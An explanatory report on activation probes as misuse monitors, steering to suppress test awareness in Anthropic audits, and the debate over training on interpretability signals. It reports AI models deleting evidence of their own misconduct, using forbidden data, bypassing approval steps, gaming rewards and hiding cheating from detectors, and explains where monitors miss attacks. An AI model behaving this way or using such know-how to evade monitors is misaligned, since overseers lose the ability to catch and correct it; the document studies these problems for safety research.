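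Real prompts to Gemini can run to about a million tokens. If an activation has 4,000 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's activations for one such prompt fill 8 gigabytes. The full set of activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, and moving it in and out made training the probes 22 times as expensive. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that they could train on short prompts and use on long ones. To test probes on long prompts, they surrounded requests with open-source code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

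The simple linear probe averages its scores over the n tokens of a text, where xⱼ is the activation of token j:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ.

Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 5 per token, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. A 100-token prompt containing the passage averages 2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same passage barely raises the average above −1, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

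An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small neural network first turns each xⱼ into a shorter list yⱼ. The probe then learns two more lists: v, which scores a token, and q, which decides how much the token counts:

f = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ).

In practice a probe has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results. If q·yⱼ is 4 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the others, each harmful token counts about 55 times as much as a harmless one. That raises the short prompt's score to 4.9, but the long prompt still scores −0.8 because its 99,950 harmless tokens together outweigh its 50 harmful ones.

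The researchers' alternative, MultiMax, drops the average and takes the highest-scoring token for each head h:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

Taking the maximum gives the example a score of 5 at either length, but one token that scores high by chance can then cause a false alarm. If this happens to one harmless token in a million, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 per cent for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59 per cent for one of 900,000. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise that takes the attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of those averages. With equal weights, a lone token at 5 among nine at −1 gives −0.4 and no flag, while a passage of ten or more harmful tokens still scores 5.

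The table shows error rates from their tests, in per cent. The last column combines all nine test sets, including several not shown, and counts flagging an ordinary request as ten times as bad as missing an attack.

| Monitor | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.2 |
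| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

Both averaging probes worked on short prompts but missed nearly every long attack. The windowed probe did almost as well as the one given expensive training on long prompts, although it had seen none itself. Google also used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search also led to designs that use maxima, and the best one performed about as well as the windowed probe.

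Kramár and colleagues report better performance than language models at over 10,000 times lower cost. The cost figure is consistent with the count for Gemma, but the performance claim depends on how errors are weighted. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly lower error than the selected probe. Under an earlier weighting, which penalised missed attacks less, the windowed probe outperformed both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the margins of error are wide, it is safer to say that the probes perform about as well as the language models, which is good enough given their much lower cost.

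### Passing the doubtful cases upwards

Even a low false positive rate is a problem when real attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks. At its error rates for short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. About one in 34 of Flash's flags would be correct, which is still too few to justify refusing every flagged request. Flash would also have to process all million requests.

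A cascade uses the probe for the easy cases and the language model for the rest. In the version used by Kramár and colleagues, two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, divide the probe's scores into three bands:

- If f ≤ τ₁, the request goes through.
- If f ≥ τ₂, the system flags it.
- If f lies between them, a language model reads the request and decides.

The developer chooses the thresholds on a separate set of labelled examples. At first, the language model handles every request. The developer then hands requests over to the probe, starting with those that have the lowest and highest scores, as long as this adds little error. At the best setting, the probe decided about 92 per cent of cases and passed about 8 per cent to Flash, though an appendix puts the share passed on nearer 3 per cent. The pair made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, though again with overlapping margins of error. The probe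 uses less compute than Flash, but adding it can still reduce errors because the two make different mistakes, and many of the harmless requests that Flash would have flagged never reach it.

To see what this does to the bill, suppose that a language-model monitor costs $1 per 1,000 requests, that a probe costs a ten-thousandth of that, and that all requests are equally long. For a million requests:

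| Set-up | Requests that the language model reads | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model on everything | 1,000,000 | $1,000.00 |
| Probe on everything | 0 | $0.10 |
| Cascade that passes on 8 per cent | 80,000 | $80.10 |

The cascade costs $0.10 for the probe plus 0.08 × $1,000 = $80 for the language model. Nearly all of the cost comes from cases the probe can't settle, so a developer saves money by making the probe more accurate but saves almost nothing by making it cheaper. The saving was larger in Google's tests, where a probe and Flash together cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Requests in those tests varied greatly in length, and a cascade saves the most when the probe can settle the longest ones.

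These findings informed the misuse probes in user-facing Gemini, which Kramár and colleagues worked on with Gemini Introspection, a Google engineering group. The error rates come from the research tests. Google's paper includes no false positive rate for the live service, but Anthropic has published a false positive rate from real traffic.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic wanted a cheaper misuse monitor than the one it already had, which Sharma and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. That monitor used separate language models to screen prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules on what to allow and forbid. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed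 to get round a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But they added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes as a replacement in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They ran into the same problem as Google. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, because harmless text outweighed the dangerous part. They fixed this with a running average that gives equal weight to the current token's score and the previous average, and used its highest value as the prompt's score. A single token scoring 1 among zeros gives 0.5, and four in a row give 0.94.

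With this change, the probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent the size of the main model. As the first stage of a cascade, it cut the compute needed for monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. In Google's tests, however, a linear probe with this kind of running average caught nearly all the attacks in very long prompts but also flagged 13.6 per cent of the harmless ones, perhaps partly because Google had tuned its training set-up for larger probes.

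The version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues designed for production works in three steps:

1. While Claude writes, a linear probe reads the activations from all its layers and keeps a running average of the scores.
2. If the average exceeds a threshold, the conversation goes to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which sees both the user's words and the answer so far.
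3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, and refuses if the total is too high.

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the weighted total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below a threshold of 0, so the answer continues. The final decision still includes the probe's score because the probe's errors overlap less with the Haiku classifier's than the errors of two separate language models overlap with each other.

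Judging an answer while the model is still writing makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations can share a harmless opening before one turns to chemistry homework and the other to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent on the shared opening. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe already scored as likely to be harmful, so that it could rate the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training. A probe with neither change let through the most attacks.

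From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic for a second check, which cleared more than 99 per cent of what it received. The system marked 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal. It used about 40 times less computation than running a single large classifier on all traffic, and about 8 times less than a cascade whose first stage was a small language model. Anthropic puts the added cost at roughly 1 per cent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

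The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the 0.05 per cent with the original 0.38 and reports a drop of 87 per cent. The technical paper reports 0.073 per cent for its version of the older system and 0.036 per cent for the cascade without a probe, which is lower than the final design's rate. The probe clearly reduced running costs and made the system more resistant to attack. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers trying to break the system found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. The rate for the older system was 0.019.

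Anthropic's announcement calls that month "deployment", while the paper calls it a "shadow deployment", in which the system scored live conversations without acting on them. The paper says that Anthropic uses the system to guard Sonnet 4.5. Later reports are more definite. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, SC Media reported that Anthropic was introducing cyber-specific probes that monitor activations while the model generates a response, and Fortune (2026) described them as flagging possible misuse in real time. Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, followed in April 2026. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity chapter in its system card, lists probe classifiers for three categories of use.

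Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, mentions blocking classifiers for chemical and biological misuse on all recent frontier models. It also lists new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic uses "classifier" for separate language models as well as probes, so the card is weaker evidence for probes than the reports on Opus 4.6.

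### Why monitoring was the low-risk choice

Probes and fixed steering vectors both take little compute to run, but a faulty probe can affect far fewer responses, which helps explain why probes went into service first. A probe leaves the model's text unchanged unless it fires. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, 9,995 of every 10,000 requests are unaffected even if the probe's direction is poor, whereas a poor steering vector would affect all 10,000.

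A developer can also test a monitor on real conversations without affecting users. In a shadow run, engineers log the monitor's scores, read a sample of the flagged conversations and adjust the threshold before they let the system refuse anything. To test steering the same way, they would have to generate a second, steered answer to every request and compare the two. This would roughly double the computation, and it would still not show how the conversation would have continued after the steered answer, because the user would have replied only to the unsteered one.

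The monitor is just as easy to remove. If it works poorly after a product update, the company can raise the threshold or turn the probe off within minutes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared this approach with building the safeguard into the model. They thought that training the main model to do the classification, or to be robust by itself, would risk side effects on its performance, make it harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process. They preferred methods that reuse the model's computations but keep the classifier separate. Google could likewise train a probe with a few thousand examples on small machines, whereas a mistake in training Gemini itself would affect everything the model does.

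Probes also fit easily into the product. Both companies already screened traffic for misuse and had procedures for refusing requests and people to review difficult cases, so a probe could take over the first stage of an existing system. It adds almost no delay because its calculations finish while the model is still running, and only the small share of requests sent to a second model have to wait.

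Stronger responses to a probe's flags carry more risk. A probe that only writes to a log can do little harm, but it doesn't stop anyone. Escalation costs money and adds a short delay, and a refusal leaves the user without an answer. By February 2026 Anthropic was moving towards stronger responses. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), it said that it might block traffic in real time and warned that this "will create friction for legitimate research".

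### False alarms and unfamiliar inputs

That friction falls mostly on a few professions. The probe that Google selected flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short requests, but 6.7 per cent of legitimate security questions, such as how a well-known data breach had happened, and 11.5 per cent of harmless security conversations over several turns. Prompted language models made similar errors, and Flash flagged 14 per cent of the security questions and 20 per cent of the conversations. At Anthropic, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. The rate for a penetration tester or a virologist can therefore be much higher than the average of 0.05 per cent over all traffic.

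A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by having a weaker model answer the flagged requests. When Fable 5's new classifiers fire, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. However, a developer that expects each false alarm to do little harm can set a lower threshold, and users may then encounter the safeguard more often. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch to the weaker model.

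Changes in the kind of input are harder to deal with, because a probe can fail on them without any visible sign. The attention probe did very well on short prompts but missed 88 per cent of long attacks. A shadow run might not have revealed this. Engineers can count false alarms by reading the conversations that a probe flags, but to count misses they would have to find harmful requests among the millions it let through. They depend instead on test sets, which cover only the shifts that someone thought of. No single probe was best on all of Google's test sets, and a new model needs a newly fitted probe because its activations differ from those of the old one.

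Language-model monitors generally generalise better than probes, which is another reason to keep one in the cascade, but they can fail in the same way, as Flash Lite did when it missed 55 per cent of long attacks. A cascade also misses any attack that the probe confidently passes, because the request never reaches the language model. Determined attackers still sometimes get past each of these monitors, so Kramár and colleagues present probes as an addition to other defences, such as measures against individual users.

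## From September 2025: steering in tests before release, and attempts to make it safe to serve

Developers came to use steering regularly in the tests they run before releasing a model, where a damaged answer harms nobody. Testers place the model in staged situations where it could misbehave, and steering can address a weakness in these tests, which is that a model may behave well only because it recognises the staging.

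### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, reports a test using 100 "honeypots", prompts that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action on any of them, while an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved on about 11 per cent. But in more than 80 per cent of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test.

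The researchers wanted to know how Sonnet 4.5 would act if it did not register the test. They collected 14 vectors that might represent this awareness:

- Four SAE features that had become more active on such tests over the course of training, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content".
- Six more SAE features, found less systematically, including "Living in a simulation or dream".
- Four differences between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

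They then steered against one vector at a time, at every token position. They tuned the strength by hand to find the largest effect that left the text coherent, and used a classifier to discard garbled answers. The table gives results in per cent.

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80 | 0 | 8–9 |
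| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100 | 0 | a few |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but most either raised misbehaviour only to between 1 and 5 per cent or didn't raise it at all. The researchers also steered with ten random SAE features of the same length. These reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so steering at that strength didn't cause misbehaviour by itself.

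In one honeypot, the model worked for a company where it had been passing trade secrets to students, and a gap in the logging gave it a chance to delete the files that proved it. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector called "Testing vs. Conversation", it began "I'd be happy to help", worked through its routine tasks and deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of a test can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't write about it. Anthropic also considered whether steering had impaired the model's reasoning. Aranguri and Bloom later found that this vector may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic saw the same in some of its own experiments. The model may therefore have deleted the files because steering had made it more obliging.

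The audit also covered 50 longer scenarios, in which another model played the user over several turns. These used weaker steering because the original strength degraded the model. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". Without steering, it did not use the data. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it wrote that using the data violated the policy, and then used it anyway. Most of the increase in misbehaviour came from the model complying in this way, with no sign that it was pursuing hidden goals.

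Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. But it still misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 even under the most effective steering vectors, and an earlier training version reacted much more strongly to the same steering. Training had therefore also improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

### Why an audit can tolerate the side effects

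The auditors needed to measure how much a rate of misbehaviour changed, so they didn't need every steered answer to be good. They could try many vectors, discard garbled answers and subtract the effect of random vectors. If steering also lowered the model's mathematics score by ten points, that would hardly affect a count of deleted files, and no customer would receive the wrong answers. Inputs on which steering shifts behaviour the wrong way weaken an audit's measurement, but in a product users would encounter those faults.

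Side effects matter in an audit when they resemble what is being measured, as when a confused model does something that looks like misconduct. One check is to try steering on a model whose behaviour is already known. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, describes a project that used models trained to act differently during evaluation. In the paper that followed, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), the researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. They then steered it with a vector taken from the model before that training. It behaved as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to treat as proof of a test. This is good evidence that steering can uncover such a difference, though a habit planted on purpose may be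 easier to switch off than one that arose in normal training.

### From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2

By June 2026 the experiment had become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards. For Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, Anthropic steered with three vectors in 200 scenarios chosen because the model often mentioned tests in them. The steering was weak, at about a hundredth of the typical length of an activation in the middle of the model, but the researchers applied it at every layer. For comparison, they used five vectors unrelated to safety, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

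Only one vector had a clear effect on both measures. It came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching, and suppressing it reduced mentions of tests and increased misbehaviour. The model became more likely to accept authorisations it couldn't verify and to bypass approval steps. It often raised the right concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic interprets this to mean that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one.

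Some of the comparison vectors changed the misbehaviour score by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come from steering itself. In the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, by contrast, random features had produced no misaligned actions. The experiment may also understate the effect. Anthropic measured awareness with probes, with a tool that translates activations into text, and by asking the model afterwards, and the three measures agreed only weakly. If the model detects a test in several ways, suppressing one direction leaves the others in place.

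Anthropic nevertheless gave the limited effect of steering as one of four reasons to trust its tests of Mythos 5, so the experiment had become part of the argument for the model's safety, though not the main part.

The same card also reports using steering to study a related problem. During training, an automatic grader scores the model's work, and the model can learn to write for the grader. The researchers suppressed three vectors for awareness of a grader in coding tasks. The model then became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward fell too, which suggests that training had encouraged these habits. The code changed little. But when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, these habits declined while awareness of a grader fell only modestly, so awareness can't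 be the whole cause.

In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that awareness of tests had so far affected behaviour only modestly. Outside researchers questioned whether that still held for the models of November 2026. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Mythos 5.2 reports such awareness in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5, but gives little or no estimate of how this affects the model's behaviour. Steering experiments had supplied that estimate for earlier models.

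A quick outside test suggests a larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a coding task that they could cheat on and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, and Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. Adding a line to a prompt takes much less effort than steering and needs no access to activations, but it can only increase a model's awareness of being tested. A prompt insisting that a situation is real may look suspicious, so auditors still have a reason to suppress that awareness by steering.

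### Three ways to limit the damage

To serve a steered model, a developer would have to control side effects that are acceptable in an audit. Researchers have tried to do this by choosing better steering directions, intervening only on unusual activations, and steering only on selected requests.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Persona Vectors*. Given the name and description of a trait, a language model writes contrasting instructions, some that encourage the trait and some that discourage it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The usual subtraction of averages gives the vector v, which the developer subtracts at run time:

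x′ = x − αv.

In tests on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this reduced evil, sycophantic and hallucinated answers, including in models that had picked up these traits from further training. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell as α grew. The automated recipe makes a direction easier to find, but the steering formula is unchanged. Chen and colleagues got better results by applying the vectors during fine-tuning.

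Lu and colleagues (2026) changed the formula. In *The Assistant Axis*, they had language models play 275 characters and compared the activations with those of the models' ordinary manner as a helpful assistant. The difference gave a direction v, the "assistant axis". Models drifted away from the assistant end in some long conversations, for example emotional ones, and when users asked them to adopt a persona in order to get round their safeguards. Activation capping sets a minimum score τ along this axis. If v has length one,

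x′ = x + max(τ − v·x, 0)v.

Suppose v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and τ = 3. The activation (2, 1, 1, 4) scores 4, so it stays the same. The activation (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 1, so capping adds 2v, which gives (2, 1, 2, 1) and a score of 3. Ordinary steering with a strength of 2 would have added 2v to both. Capping also can't overshoot, because it adds only enough to raise the score to τ.

Lu and colleagues capped a range of layers in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with τ at the 25th percentile of scores recorded beforehand. Harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by roughly half, and scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional understanding did not fall. This is a far better tradeoff than with the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. However, the researchers chose the layers and the threshold after trying many combinations, and the best of many settings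 tends to look slightly better than it is. Capping also protects only against harm that involves a departure from the assistant's usual manner, so the score may never fall below τ when a model helps with a dangerous request in its normal voice.

Conditional steering adds a switch. A probe or a similar test gives the request a score s, and the model computes

x′ = x + gαv, where g = 1 if s > τ and g = 0 otherwise.

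In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) steered models towards refusal only when the prompt's activations were similar enough to a "condition vector" for harmful requests. The models refused many more harmful requests and still answered most harmless ones.

When the switch stays off, the model's abilities don't change, so the average loss depends on how often it turns on by mistake. The stronger refusal clamp lowered Phi-3 Mini's school mathematics score by 47 percentage points. If a switch wrongly turned that clamp on for one problem in a hundred, the average loss would be about 0.47 points. The clamp would still impair the model just as much on the problems that triggered it, and if the probe missed an attack, the model would respond without steering.

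Developers also have alternatives to conditional steering once a probe has fired. The service can refuse, have a second model check, or hand the request to a weaker model, and each of these has a more predictable result than altering an activation. The case for steering is stronger when a developer wants to adjust an answer without withholding it, for instance to make it less flattering.

### Steering inside a serving system

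A company that serves a model to millions of people combines requests from many users into a batch, so that its chips can load each part of the weights once and apply it to the whole batch.

A fixed vector for all users is easy to serve in a batch. Adding αv after a layer adds a constant to the layer's output, so a developer can build it into the model. If users need different vectors, or only some requests need one, the server has to track which row of the batch gets which change. Serving software already does something similar for LoRA, the small sets of added weights used in fine-tuning. EasySteer, an open-source framework from 2025, brings steering to vLLM, a widely used serving program.

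Steering causes more trouble when servers reuse computation. As a model processes text, each layer stores numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. When many requests begin with the same long instructions, the server can process the instructions once and reuse the stored keys and values. Steering at layer 20 changes what later layers store, so steered and unsteered requests can't share the keys and values from those layers. With 10,000 tokens of instructions and ten steering settings, the server would have to process 100,000 tokens instead of 10,000 and keep ten versions of the later layers' keys and values. It could avoid this by steering only after the shared instructions, but the model would then process the instructions without steering, and the effect might be weaker.

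If steering turns on in the middle of an answer, the stored numbers for earlier tokens come from the unsteered model and those for later tokens from the steered one. The server can either recompute the earlier numbers, which takes time, or continue with a combination that the developer may never have tested. Setting α back to zero restores the original model only for a fresh start, because the steered words and their stored numbers remain in an ongoing conversation.

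Many services also save time by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. If the developer steers only the large model, it will reject more of the drafted tokens and the service will slow down.

Capping avoids most of these problems when it applies to everyone, because all requests follow the same rule and can share stored computation. It also takes little compute. In Llama 3.3 70B, an activation has 8,192 numbers, so one cap takes about 33,000 operations per token. Caps at 16 layers would take about half a million, compared with roughly 140 billion for the model itself. Testing is the larger burden, because a capped model is in effect a new model and the developer has to repeat its evaluations.

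### The safeguard that Anthropic withdrew

Steering is known to have come closest to routine service in a safeguard for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Users would not be told. Anthropic expected the change to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

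The developer wanted this conditional intervention to make the model less capable, which is an unusual aim. The loss of ability that makes steering unattractive in other products would have been useful here.

The secrecy drew immediate objections. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points to a plausible conflict with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, under which Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Commitments about a model's trained behaviour reassure users less if a company can secretly alter the model after training, so Forethought wants developers to take guarantees about the running system just as seriously.

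Anthropic backed down within two days. In statements that Willison reproduces, it apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8. The company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said it had chosen an invisible one because it could target that more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false positives.

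In the revised system card, Anthropic confirms that the first version modified the model's capabilities at run time. It also says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, along with what it calls apparent distress. Anthropic tracked this partly with probes on the model's activations and found no increase over the unmodified model in the launched version.

Anthropic therefore did alter a frontier model while serving it to the public, as a standing safeguard rather than a demonstration like Golden Gate Claude. Its published wording doesn't establish that it used steering vectors. If it did, steering entered production about half a year after probes and was withdrawn within days. Anthropic said it withdrew the safeguard because users should be able to see a safeguard, so the episode is weak evidence about whether steering had worked well enough to keep. Whether OpenAI or Google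 steers any model it serves is still an open question.

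## The dispute over training on internal signals

Critics of Anthropic's withdrawn safeguard objected mainly to its secrecy. Many AI safety researchers have a more basic objection to training on internal signals. They consider it off limits because they think it ruins the detector it depends on.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, stated the objection in March 2025, when he called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Mowshowitz argued that developers should train only on a model's output, not on what interpretability tools reveal about how the model produced it. Developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. OpenAI had just reported a similar effect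 with written reasoning. When it penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model learned to cheat without writing about it.

Byrnes also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The deception probe described earlier has this problem because it gave both an honest activation and a disguised deceptive one a score of 0, so a penalty on the score can't favour the honest one.

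*The Story So Far*, an Astral Codex Ten post, illustrates the problem with an AI penalized for thinking about cats. During training, the AI can store the concept somewhere else. If the developer waits until training is over, the AI can't move the concept so easily, but it may still reach the same conclusions through a related idea that the developer's probe missed, such as cats as a metaphor.

Yudkowsky's argument leaves open how much honesty and how much concealment a particular method produces. A method that mostly produced honesty could still be worth using if the developer had another way to detect the remaining concealment. Much of the later dispute is about whether that second check would still work after the training.

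### What is left to check afterwards

Training on behaviour can also teach a model to look good without being good, but a critic commenting on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argued that it leaves the developer more to examine afterwards. If training on behaviour makes a model act well, the developer can still read its chain of thought to see why, and then check the activations behind it. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is no deeper level left to check. The model may have improved, or it may have learned to represent the same intentions in a form the tools don't detect.

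Many researchers therefore want to reserve interpretability as a kind of test set, the data that machine learning developers keep out of training so they can measure what a model has really learned. Developers can likewise use a detector kept out of training to measure a model's intentions.

Training on a probe can reduce the number of deceptive models yet increase the number released. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models, of which 200 are deceptive, and withholds every model its probe flags. If the probe flags 90 per cent of the deceptive models, the developer releases the other 20. If training on the probe cuts the number of deceptive models to 100 but all of them evade the probe, the developer releases all 100.

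| Approach | Deceptive models produced | Caught before release | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe used only for testing | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Training on the probe, no other detector | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Training on the probe, second detector catches 90 per cent | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Training on the probe, second detector catches 30 per cent | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Training on the probe makes deception half as common, but without a second detector it leads the developer to release five times as many deceptive models. Training on the probe is the better policy if the second detector is good enough, but the detector has to catch at least 80 of the remaining 100 models for the developer to do as well as it would have without that training.

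Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasting, has proposed that developers may train on some measures of alignment as long as they hold others back for testing and don't train on those or on anything remotely similar. The rule covers behaviour as well as internal signals, so it would also forbid training on behaviour if the only remaining test were a similar test of behaviour.

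It is hard to judge how similar two detectors are. They may miss the same cases from the start, for example because the same people wrote the training examples for both. They may also start with different weaknesses but both get worse once the developer trains the model on one of them. Two probes on neighbouring layers could easily have both problems. A probe and a language model that reads the answers look more independent, but if the model being trained learns to describe its cheating as sound engineering, it may fool both. The developer can't tell which row of the table applies without measuring how well the second detector works after the training.

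Even if a developer never trains on a detector, acting on its results gives some advantage to models that evade it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar decision from February 2026, when Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards during training. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed. The warning signs were in the model's text, but a developer could respond to a probe in the same way. Such a decision selects among a handful of versions. Choosing the best of eight supplies at most three bits of information, since 2³ = 8, whereas a reward penalty based on the detector can influence every one of thousands of updates. The penalty therefore gives training far more opportunities to find a model that evades the detector.

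### Nanda's reply

The argument intensified in February 2026 over plans by Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using them to choose what a model learns from each training example. If a text solves a mathematics problem in a pirate's voice, ordinary training teaches both the mathematics and the voice. Goodfire wants to identify the two lessons inside the model and keep only the mathematics. One of the critical posts that followed, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, called this the forbidden technique and asked whether the company was managing the risk properly.

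Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, defended the research in reply. He didn't know whether using these methods on frontier models would be good for safety overall, but he thought it a mistake not to find out. He regarded the special treatment of internals as a double standard, because all training pushes a model towards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Human ratings are also a proxy, and a model can raise them by flattering the raters. In his view, whether a proxy is safe to train on depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

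Nanda also thinks developers could use a model's internals to specify goals that are hard to express through behaviour, such as acting for the right reason. A model might report an accounting error because the figures are wrong or because it suspects a test, and perhaps only its activations would show which. Developers most need to know the reason in situations they can't stage in advance.

He then questioned how much there was to protect. In February he knew of no lie detector that he trusted, and in the comments he said that misuse probes were the only important use of internals anyone had yet demonstrated. This part of his case has since weakened. By June Anthropic was citing a steering experiment among its reasons to trust its tests of Mythos 5, so a developer would have had more to lose if its training made such tests uninformative. But his point counts against the critics' assumption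 that leaving internals out of training is enough to make them a good test, because a detector can be bad even if nobody has trained on it.

### Which methods worry him most

Nanda thinks some training on internals is less risky than other kinds, and he expects it to work best when the model has an acceptable alternative to the penalized behavior. Suppose that cheating on a task earns 1.0, an honest solution earns 0.9, and a probe takes 0.3 off the reward for any cheating it detects. Detected cheating then earns 0.7, which is less than honesty, and undetected cheating earns only 0.1 more than honesty. If the task has no honest solution and honest attempts earn nothing, detected cheating still earns 0.7 and undetected cheating earns 1.0, so training keeps pushing the model to cheat and to hide it.

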